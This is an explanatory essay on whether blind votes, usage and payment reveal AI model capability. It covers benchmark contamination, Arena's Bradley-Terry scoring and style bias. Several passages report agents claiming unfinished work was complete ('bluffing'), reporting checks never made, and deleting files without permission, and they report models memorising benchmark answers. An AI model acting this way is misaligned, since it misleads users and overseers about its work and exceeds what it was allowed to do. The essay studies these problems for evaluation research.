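# User preference and paid usage as evidence of AI model capability

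## What a user's choice can and cannot reveal about a model

User preference and paid usage are two kinds of evidence about an AI model's capability, meaning what it can do when asked, as distinct from how pleasant, cheap or well marketed it is. Preference data come from people who read two answers and pick one. Usage data come from records of which models people run, what they pay and whether they come back. An older kind of evidence is the static benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. People look to users' choices partly because benchmark scores have become hard to trust.

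### How benchmark scores go wrong

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report or change request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests it has not seen. For eighteen months, AI companies reported their models' scores in launch announcements. OpenAI then abandoned the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

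OpenAI had two reasons. The first was that many tasks were flawed. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that an OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them flawed. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for repairs to bugs that the description left out. That makes about 82 flawed tasks in 500, so a model working only from the descriptions should have scored no higher than around 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The second reason was that models had memorized some of the tasks. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, and all three reproduced the original fix or the exact task text for at least some of them. Google's model did so from a task's ID alone. The two faults compound each other, because a model that saw the fix in training can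 supply a function name that the test requires but the task omits.

OpenAI told developers to use a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI sells models that these tests rank. It also published its findings without the task-by-task labels that outsiders need to check them, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Still, the first audit counted against OpenAI's own benchmark and models, which makes it easier to believe.

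A model's score can be inflated by leaked test items or by training towards a test without seeing its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) separates the two. It gave four base models (models that have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants) a few solved examples and one question, and let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark. The paper then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. A model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, so 68.6 is better read as a floor.

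To check for training towards a test, the same paper reran 89 coding tasks using versions in which other researchers had slightly altered the requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

A developer can also choose which scores to publish. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, but gave no results for competitors and disclosed nothing about the test's contents. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

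Once every strong model scores near the top of a benchmark, its scores no longer separate those models well, even if nobody has cheated on it. Researchers call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues, 2026) found it in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, more often in the older ones. Keeping the test data private did not make a benchmark last longer, but having experts curate it did. Many benchmarks also measure something other than what people do with models. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) sorted common uses into six groups, such as summarising and reviewing a user's own work, and found a fitting benchmark for only four.

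### Four signals from users

User choices are attractive as evidence of a model's capability because nobody can leak a customer's next purchase into a training set. There are four main kinds of such evidence. The cheapest to collect is the blind vote, in which a person picks the better of two answers before learning which models wrote them. The public site Arena ranks models largely from these votes. Use is the amount of work that people send to a model. Payment is the amount they spend on it, and willingness to pay is the most they would spend. Retention is the share of a starting group of users who are still active after a given time.

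Companies count and bill use in tokens, units of text about as long as a word or part of one. Much of the heavier use runs through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model, so several companies may sell API access to the same one at different prices. A closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners.

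### Revealed preference

Paul Samuelson gave economics a precise form of the idea that purchases reveal what people value. Theories of demand in 1938, when he proposed it, rested on utility, which no one could observe, so he started from purchases instead. If a person buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they have revealed a preference for the bundle they bought. To be consistent, they must never buy the other bundle while they can still afford the first. For example, if a firm spends $1,000 on 100 tasks from a model priced at $10 per task, when the same money would have bought 500 tasks from a model priced at $2, it has revealed that it prefers the 100. If it buys the 500 next month at the same prices, either its choices are inconsistent or something has changed, perhaps its work or what it knows about the models.

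Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule in 1950 from pairs of choices to chains of them. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that a finite list of purchases satisfies a version of this rule exactly when some utility function, a numerical ranking of the options, could have produced it. Any rescaling of that function that keeps the order fits the choices equally well. So a choice between two models shows which one that buyer ranks higher, but not by how much.

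A choice shows what a person preferred among the options, prices and information they had, but not why they preferred it. The firm with the $10 model may have found it more accurate. It may equally have found it faster, had a discount on other software from the same vendor, or read one good review. The invoice would be the same in each case, and the theory gives no way to tell whether capability was the reason. Concluding from customers' choices that a model is more capable therefore requires an assumption about why they chose it.

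Economists have worked longer on the opposite problem of how far to believe stated preference, which is what people say they would choose without having to act on it. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) sets out the tests that the field developed: whether stated values match real payments, whether the format of the question rewards a truthful answer, and whether respondents believe that their answers will matter. A blind vote is hard to classify because it is a real choice between two real answers, but the voter pays nothing and loses nothing by choosing badly, which is the usual complaint about surveys.

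One experiment asked six language models to advise a household on how much tax to accept for cleaner rivers. The two newest models answered coherently, in that their support fell as the tax rose and they valued a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one. But for a household earning $75,000, their valuations averaged about four and six times those of the people who had taken the original survey. Coherent answers can therefore be incorrect, and a customer who consistently buys the same model every month may likewise be mistaken about it.

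### Three conditions for reading capability from a choice

A user's choice is better evidence of a model's capability when the user can judge the result, bears the consequences of a bad choice and has real alternatives.

Users can judge some kinds of work easily. A programmer who runs the code may know within minutes whether it does the job. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may never find out that the answer was wrong, and will choose by what they can see, such as fluency or confidence. Timing also matters, because a voter decides seconds after reading an answer, while a subscriber decides whether to renew after perhaps a month of using the results. Judging probably gets harder as models improve, because fewer people can assess an expert-level answer.

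*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines a "price of error" as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. It estimates this price for medical diagnosis from American data on malpractice claims. A lawsuit costs about $500,000, and by the paper's figures roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to one, which gives about $333 per error. This estimates the doctor's loss. The patient may lose far more, and a doctor who weighed only the $333 would buy less accuracy than the patient would want. The gap is even wider for an employee whose company pays a flat fee and whose client bears the consequences of a mistake.

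The user has to know about the alternatives, be able to afford them and be allowed to use them. If an employer approves a single model, heavy use of it shows that the staff prefer it to having no model. Switching also has to be practical. A developer whose software calls a model through an API may be able to try a competitor in an afternoon, but a hospital that took a year to approve one vendor can't switch that quickly.

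### Two models, two markets

Even when all three conditions hold, a buyer may not choose the more capable model. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of tasks and costs $2 a task, while model B succeeds on 90% and costs $10. The buyer pays whether or not the task succeeds, knows both success rates, and gets a value V from each success and nothing from a failure. The expected gain per task is 0.8V − 2 with A and 0.9V − 10 with B, so B is better only when a success is worth more than $80.

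| Value of one success | Expected gain with A | Expected gain with B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −$0.40 | −$8.20 | neither |
| $30 | $22 | $17 | A |
| $80 | $62 | $62 | either |
| $200 | $158 | $170 | B |

Suppose nine in ten copywriting jobs are worth $30 and the tenth is worth $200, while in contract law the proportions are reversed. Model A gets 90% of the copywriting tasks and 10% of the legal ones, even though the models and the capability gap between them are the same in both trades. Market share also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or spending. In copywriting, model B handles 10% of the tasks but receives about 36% of the money, because each of its tasks costs five times as much as one of A's.

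Model B is worth its higher price when the value of a success exceeds the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate. If B costs $8 more per attempt and a success is worth $100, a buyer who picks B must believe that its success rate is more than 8 percentage points higher. A choice can therefore put a lower bound on the capability gap if the observer knows what the work is worth and the buyer's belief is right. Market data seldom include the value of the work or evidence that the buyer is right.

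If a failure also does damage, the damage adds to V, and buyers move to B sooner. But if the buyer can spot failures for free and A's attempts fail independently, retrying once after each failure raises A's success rate to 96% at an average cost of $2.40, and B no longer has an advantage. If A always fails on the same fifth of tasks, the retry wastes money. The ability to judge results therefore makes a buyer's choice better informed but can also lead the buyer to choose the weaker model.

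A user's choice may also depend on speed. Zellinger and Thomson compared reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer, with ordinary ones on hard mathematics questions. If waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent, but if waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. They expect mistakes to cost more than model fees in most serious work and advise businesses to buy the strongest model available. If they are right, demand in such work should favour more capable models. However, their argument relies on assumed costs and one mathematics benchmark, and they did not observe what buyers do.

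### Goodhart's law and the cost of faking

Goodhart's law, in its usual wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the point in 1975 about monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about schools in 1976, that test scores become a poorer guide to achievement once they are the goal of teaching. Benchmarks fit Campbell's description closely. Votes, use and revenue are open to the same problem, because developers will also try to raise them if customers and investors start to rank models by them. Gaming a measure means raising the score without a matching rise in what it is meant to measure, and the practical question is how much money and effort gaming each measure takes.

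Faking a paying customer costs money, whereas slipping a test set into training data costs almost nothing. In Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets, a signal separates good from bad when it costs the good less to send. Retention could work this way, because users of a strong model may stay of their own accord, while the developer of a weak one would have to keep paying users to stay. But a developer that secretly buys its own service gets most of the money back, less the computing cost and any middleman's fee. A rich company may also be able to afford a signal that a better but poorer one can't.

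A signal that is costly to fake does not necessarily track capability. Suppose model B's developer cuts its price from $10 to $4. The threshold job value for choosing B falls from $80 to $20. Copywriters with $30 jobs now gain $23 with B and $22 with A, so they all switch, and B's share of copywriting rises from 10% to 100%. Every purchase is genuine, and the developer has given up $6 on each task it was already selling, but B still succeeds on 90% of tasks, as it did before the price cut.

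## How blind votes become a ranking

In a blind vote, the voter sees neither the price nor the name of the model, so a price cut can't affect the result. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has collected such votes since 2023. By June 2026, Arena had counted more than 82 million votes across its whole site. Its text ranking of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and is based on 9,241,799 votes.

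### One comparison

Arena's users write the questions, so there is no fixed test set to leak. A user types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user can ask the same pair follow-up questions before voting for one answer or calling a tie. The site then reveals both names and draws new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. Users can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't count towards the ranking.

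Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from people who came to chat with a single model. In a tenth of those chats, the site shows two answers from randomly drawn models. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Perhaps users had got used to that company's style, or its models are better at continuing a chat that another of its models began. Arena estimates both biases and removes them when it computes the scores. Hiding the models' names therefore does not hide every clue to an answer's origin, nor does it stop voters from rewarding style.

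### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model one number, s, and assumes that the difference between two models' numbers determines how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The difference s_A − s_B is the logarithm of A's odds of beating B, which are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing.

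Nobody can observe s directly, so Arena chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes. If A's true chance of winning is p, the probability of that result is proportional to p^60 × (1 − p)^40, which is largest when p is 0.6. The odds are then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

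Adding a third model makes the problem harder. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 votes. No set of scores can match all three results, because odds multiply along a chain. If A's odds against B and B's odds against C are both 1.5, A's odds against C must be 2.25, which is a 69% win rate. The best fit puts A 0.27 above B and B 0.27 above C, which gives A a predicted win rate of 57% against B and 63% against C. Over A's 200 votes, that adds up to the 120 wins it actually had. A maximum-likelihood fit of this kind always matches each model's total wins.

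Scores such as 0.27 are awkward to read, so Arena rescales them to resemble the Elo ratings used to rank chess players. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, turns 0.27 into 47 points. On this scale, a model d points ahead of another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. Only the differences between scores affect these predictions, so a score of 1,500 means nothing by itself. Arena fits all the votes together instead of updating ratings after every game, as chess does, and it can add terms to the fit to correct for factors such as an answer's style.

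### What a gap in points means

In early September 2026, the first model in the text ranking had 1,507 points and the tenth had 1,492, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 15-point gap implies that the leader wins about 52% of the votes between the two. By 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501 (Arena, 2026). With that 26-point gap, the leader's expected share is 1/(1 + 10^(−26/400)), or just under 54%.

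| Gemini 4 Carbon against | Gap in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (second place) | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (tenth place) | 26 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (a cheap model) | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B (a small open-weight model) | 222 | 78% |

These shares count a tie as half a win for each side. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that Arena's voters called a tie in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models in data up to August 2024. If that rate still holds, 100 comparisons between the first- and tenth-ranked models would produce about 36 wins for the leader, 29 losses and 35 ties.

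A small gap in votes can still hide a large gap in capability. Suppose two models do equally well on 90 of every 100 prompts because those prompts are easy, and only one can handle the other ten. The better model wins half of the 90 and all of the ten, or 55% of the votes, which gives it a lead of 35 rating points. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place. A slight advantage on every prompt could produce the same lead.

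Arena's ranking for web development, where users ask models to build pages and apps, spreads the models out more. In the November issue of the same weekly report, IT之家 listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1824 points and an OpenAI model tenth with 1743, a gap that implies the leader would win 61% of the votes between them. OpenAI had four models in that top ten. The text ranking had a different leader and no OpenAI model in its top 15, although it had included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. The wider spread may mean that models differ more in coding than in conversation, or that users can judge a web page more easily than an essay.

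### Why rank overstates the differences

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so Arena publishes it with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the votes reasonably well. In the November figures from IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 1527, with a margin of 10 points either way, after 4,262 votes. Gemini 4 Argon, in second place, has 1520, with a margin of 5, after 27,193 votes. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the models is the square root of 10² + 5², or about 11 points. Their scores differ by 7, so the votes don't yet show which model is better. The 26-point gap between first and tenth place also has a margin of about 11, so it is very probably real, but it could be from 15 to 37 points. That corresponds to an expected share of between 52% and 55% of the votes for the first-place model against the tenth.

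Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many votes. Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes and a margin of 9, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had 22,408 votes and a margin of 5.

A ranking turns these small, uncertain differences into whole places. Claude Opus 4.6 was second in early September with 1505 points and eighth in November with 1503, mostly because new models had arrived just above it. Arena's page for the same week in November put it seventh. The problem is worse when there are few votes. A December 2025 text ranking on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), based on only 52,096 votes, put a Baidu model first after 179 votes. The model's score had a margin of error of 47 points, and the site listed its possible rank as 1 to 38.

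Even the margins of error may be too narrow if they assume that votes are independent. In the data up to August 2024, Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times as much variance as independent votes would produce, so the margins should be about 30% wider. In a newer set from 2025, the excess variance was only 13%. Collecting more votes also doesn't remove the effect of a preference that most voters share. If people tend to choose the more confident of two answers, a ranking based on nine million votes will still reflect that tendency.

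### Votes and expert judgment

Treating a vote as evidence of capability assumes that voters tend to choose the answer a knowledgeable judge would. Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues checked this in the 2024 paper that introduced Arena's method and found that the votes agreed with expert judgment, as Bakshi and colleagues recount. That was a reasonable basis for trusting the site at the time, but the models involved are now far down the list. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, ranked 284th of 427 in November 2026. Users and experts probably agree less often about today's models, whose answers are harder to judge.

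The nearest thing to a later check is a leaderboard Arena launched in July 2026, which accounts for the factual accuracy of models' answers as well as users' preferences. Arena would have had little reason to build it if votes already captured accuracy. But the leaderboard doesn't replace the 2024 comparison, because an accurate answer can still be poor advice or bad code.

Later the same month Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional rating while votes accumulate. Arena describes these ratings as calibrated, presumably to human votes, in which case they will reproduce the voters' mistakes. AI judges aren't an easy substitute for experts either. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

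### One score per model

The Bradley-Terry method also assumes that A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C determine how often A should beat C. The 2024 paper did not test this assumption. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu gave an example of how it can fail, using two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener comparing them attends only to the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. When that recording is compared with a completely different piece, the result depends much more on the listener's taste.

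AI companies sell many near-copies: dated versions of one model, or large and small models from one generation. Bakshi and colleagues looked for Debreu's effect among them in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before they used any votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from one company, or unrelated. They then allowed each kind of relationship its own multiplier, k:

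log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B)

They set k, which multiplies the log-odds, to 1 for pairs of unrelated models. If one score per model were enough, k would also be 1 for related models, but they estimated 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of the same model, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

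The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, for example, beat the version with 8 billion in 64.7% of their 7,797 direct votes, leaving out ties. That puts the larger model about 105 points ahead on Arena's scale. Their results against the same other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%, or a lead of about 73 points.

One explanation is that much of what sways a voter has little to do with overall quality. A voter's impression of an answer can be treated as the model's score plus noise, such as a liking for bullet points. When two related models both use bullet points, that noise affects both answers and largely cancels out, so a smaller difference in quality can decide the vote. If the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, then k = 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two related answers. A k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47. Similar wording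 and formatting did predict more decisive votes, and better than similar meaning did. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because models from one family resemble each other in many ways at once.

The size of the effect depends partly on how ties are counted. People called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. When the researchers counted each tie as half a win, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19. The estimate for versions also comes from only 17 pairs. But the effect persisted when the mix of prompts changed, and launching at about the same time didn't explain it, since the multiplier was 0.99 for unrelated models released within two weeks of each other. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a multiplier of 1.24 for versions, though with much more uncertainty.

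Correcting the scores barely changed the order of the leaderboard. In the larger data set, the average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters most to developers who want to know whether a new version of their model beats the old one, because the leaderboard understates the difference. In simulations, the estimated win rate stayed about 2.5 percentage points off no matter how many votes compared the versions with other companies' models. About 260 direct votes between the two versions brought the error down to 3 points, and more direct votes would reduce it further.

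Near-copies may also distort choices among more than two models, as users usually face in a market. Arena shows only two text answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose among three. When the third answer was a near-copy of one of the others, it took votes mainly from the one it resembled. The shift was small, about 10% in the odds, and could not be distinguished from zero when they compared choices on the same prompt. A company that releases five similar models may therefore split its own share of users among them, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

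### From votes to agent sessions

People increasingly give models whole jobs, which a vote between two short answers doesn't assess well. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks in many steps. In one week around the launch, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, according to Arena's announcement. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%. Some sessions run to hundreds of exchanges, and few people would go through the same job twice to compare two agents.

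Arena assigns a randomly chosen model to each session and never tells the user which one it was. It records how the session goes and compares each model's average result with the average across all models. If users approve 70% of tasks done with one model and the average for all models is 60%, that model's effect is +10 percentage points. Some users are easier to please than others and some bring easier work, but with enough sessions, random assignment gives every model a similar mix.

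Arena's headline score, called net improvement, is a plain average of the effects on several measures. Arena's November 2026 guide lists four. "Task completion" records whether the user finally approved or disapproved of a task. "Praise versus complaint" compares the positive and negative remarks in the user's messages. "Steerability" concerns the user's corrections, and "bash reliability" concerns the typed commands an agent uses to operate a computer.

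Arena has already had to redefine two of these. Steerability originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made many mistakes had more chances to score than one that got things right the first time, which earned nothing. Since 30 September the measure has covered every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections count more heavily against a model. The bash measure had a similar flaw, because it measured only how quickly a model recovered from an error. Since 12 October it has counted failures per command, with a language model deciding which failures were the agent's fault. Arena said many models' scores shifted as a result, although the models had not changed.

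On 8 October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which initially compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It counts three kinds of failure: acting beyond what the user asked or allowed, attributing to the user something the evidence contradicts, and claiming unfinished work is complete. Agents had deleted files without permission and reported checks they never made.

Some of these measures still depend on what users think, and others don't:

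| Measure | What decides the result | User preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | The user's choice between two answers | Yes |
| Task completion | The user's approval or disapproval | Yes, but of one result with nothing beside it |
| Praise versus complaint | The user's remarks | Yes, but of one result with nothing beside it |
| Steerability | The user's corrections and reactions to them | Mostly |
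| Bash reliability | Whether commands fail through the agent's fault | No |
| Alignment Index | What the agent did or claimed, set against the session's evidence | No |

Three of the four equally weighted measures in the headline score come from users' reactions. Those reactions are probably better informed than a vote on a short answer, because the user has had time to work with the result. The rankings also differ from those based on chat votes. In the November figures reported by IT之家, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh for text but first among agents, with a net improvement of 27.44% against 19.12% for the next model.

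Even with random assignment, some failures may go uncounted. If disappointed users leave without voting, a bad model loses fewer points than it should, and the size of this effect differs from model to model. Arena may also switch models mid-session when it expects a response to fail and break the session, which could keep some of the worst failures out of a model's results.

A more serious problem is that users judge only what they can see, so they may approve unfinished work. Arena noticed at the launch that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as finished, which it called "bluffing". A user who believes the agent will press "approve", and this will raise the model's task-completion score. If Arena detects the deception, the Alignment Index counts the session as a failure, but this does not lower the headline score because the index is a separate ranking.

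## What voters reward besides correct answers

Voters often can't check whether an answer is accurate, so even an honest voter may choose the one that is longer, better laid out or more flattering. Models that regularly write such answers will rank higher than their capability alone would justify.

### Controlling for style

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many people who had used both thought Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, looked for the explanation in the length and formatting of the answers. It added four features to the Bradley-Terry fit: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the formula becomes

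log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + γ × z

where z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. Before scaling, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 therefore scores 0.33, while 520 against 500 scores only 0.02.

The fit can separate γ from the models' scores because each model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next. If models win more often on the prompts where they write more than their opponents, γ is positive. The adjusted score estimates how a model would do against opponents whose answers had the same length and formatting.

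Length had the largest weight, 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text each had a weight of about 0.03 or less. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of votes between equal models. That advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, the gap between them is 0.41 in log-odds. If A's answers are also typically one standard deviation longer, length accounts for 0.25 of that gap, leaving 0.16, so A would win only 54% of votes at equal length.

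Some models moved a long way when LMSYS made the correction. Models share a rank when the votes can't separate them.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
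| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Both small models fell, which fits what users had suspected. But the correction may also take away points that a model earned. The weight on lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the fit, and 0.031 when it included length. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the first estimate had included the effect of length. The weight on length may be inflated in the same way by something LMSYS didn't measure, such as completeness. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step working, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

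*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, raises the same objection. The 2024 correction changed the ranking, but it could not show whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. A randomised trial could do so by showing some voters a long answer and others a short one with the same content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

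The correction can also remove too little, because it covers only the features someone has chosen to measure. In 2025 Arena added emoji and tone, using a language model to grade each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. After this change, Grok 3 and a specially tuned version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Some of that lead may come from capability rather than tone, since newer models tended to be more capable and also to give more positive answers. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

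### A demand model of Arena votes

Economists estimate how much car buyers care about features such as size and fuel economy by studying which cars they choose. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies the same approach to Arena votes. The votes come from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025, and the main estimates use 85,257 of them, covering 70 models.

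In this approach, voters pick the answer that gives them more satisfaction, which economists call utility. They vote that both answers are bad when neither reaches a minimum level of utility. Part of the utility comes from visible features of the answer, including its length, readability, tone and formatting, and the rest comes from the model's general quality. Tastes may vary with the person and the prompt. For example, a voter might like a table in a comparison of laptops but not in a poem.

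Caoui estimates this in two steps. Caoui first estimates the weights on the visible features and each model's average quality after accounting for those features, then relates that quality to the model's benchmark scores, how much text it can take in, and whether it is a reasoning model. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. Caoui combines seven of these scores into an index from 0 to 100.

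Voters preferred models with higher benchmark scores. A model that scored ten points higher on the index than an otherwise identical opponent would get about 58% of the votes that pick a winner. The votes are blind, so voters can't simply be following published scores, and capability is the obvious explanation for the preference. But the second step doesn't account for a model's release date, so part of the apparent effect of the index may come from other improvements in newer models.

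Higher knowledge scores raised a model's appeal on every kind of prompt. Higher coding scores raised it on coding and mathematics prompts, but were associated with lower appeal on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information. Caoui suggests that gains in coding may reduce fluency elsewhere.

Voters also rewarded length. For the average voter, an extra standard deviation of length, or roughly 1,200 tokens, had the same effect as 20 more points on the benchmark index. As in the LMSYS analysis, some of this effect may reflect a preference for complete answers. Voters disagreed about length much more than about capability. If tastes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, the estimates imply that about a quarter of voters prefer the shorter answer on a typical prompt, while almost nobody prefers the model with the lower benchmark scores.

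Voters liked reasoning models less than ordinary ones with the same benchmark scores. A reasoning model needed about 11 more points on the index to be equally popular. Most had a large enough benchmark lead to make up for this, and reasoning models were among the most popular. Caoui attributes the penalty to their slowness. This is plausible, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena that corrects its ranking for loading time as well as length and formatting, but the Arena data don't record how long voters waited.

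The penalty could also come from the index. Mathematics and coding, where long intermediate work helps most, make up half of its weight, but most people on Arena ask about other things, so the index may overstate how much better a reasoning model's everyday answers are. When Caoui replaced it with separate scores for knowledge and coding, the penalty shrank by a third, which suggests that slowness isn't the whole explanation.

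Caoui then used the estimated tastes to calculate how much better off users were with the models available in July 2025 than with those from July 2024. He weighted the topics to match what people ask ChatGPT. Assuming users choose the best model for each prompt, average utility rose from 4.60 to 6.35. To separate intelligence from style, he recalculated the 2025 figure as if every model wrote in the average style of 2024, and got 5.66. Improved intelligence accounts for 1.06 of the 1.75 gain, or 61%. The rest comes from answers that suit users better in length, tone and format.

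| Type of prompt | Share of the gain from model intelligence |
|---|---|
| Coding | 71% |
| Mathematics | 68% |
| Writing | 65% |
| Information seeking | 60% |
| Casual conversation | 57% |
| Practical guidance | 56% |

Intelligence mattered most for coding and mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, but the differences between tasks are modest. Even for practical guidance, such as planning a trip, intelligence accounted for more than half of the gain. If users stick with one company for everything, intelligence accounts for 58% of the gain overall. Caoui also estimates the gain at $37 to $53 per user a month. These amounts are scaled up from a survey-based estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month in 2024, so they are no more reliable than the survey.

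The 61% also includes the benefit of having more models to choose from. Caoui's market grew from 11 models in 2024 to 22 in 2025. In his formula, each model adds another chance of an answer that suits the user, so choice has value even when the models are equally good. If the 2025 market had contained two copies of every 2024 model, the formula would have shown a gain of ln 2, or 0.69, even though no model had improved. That is about two-thirds of the 1.06 attributed to intelligence. However, counting all extra length as style understates capability's share, because some of that length is useful content. The true share for capability could be well below 61% or somewhat above it.

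Caoui's results support using votes as evidence of capability, because voters tended to choose models with higher benchmark scores. They also show that a vote total is hard to interpret on its own, because two models with the same total may have earned it in different ways, one by solving more problems and the other by writing longer answers.

### Mistakes that voters miss

Even if voters prefer the more capable model on average, they may miss errors in individual answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations that users had rated. Most were about things like recipes or feelings, and only 12 answers made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. Many of the errors were hard to spot, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors, and two concerned health. In two cases the user chose the answer with the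 most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, deliberately tested the model and caught it inventing things. A sample of 12 can't show how often voters reward errors, but it does show that users miss some errors in ordinary conversations.

Researchers can plant errors in answers so that they know which answer is worse. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers need to know or look up the facts to catch a false date, but not to notice bad grammar.

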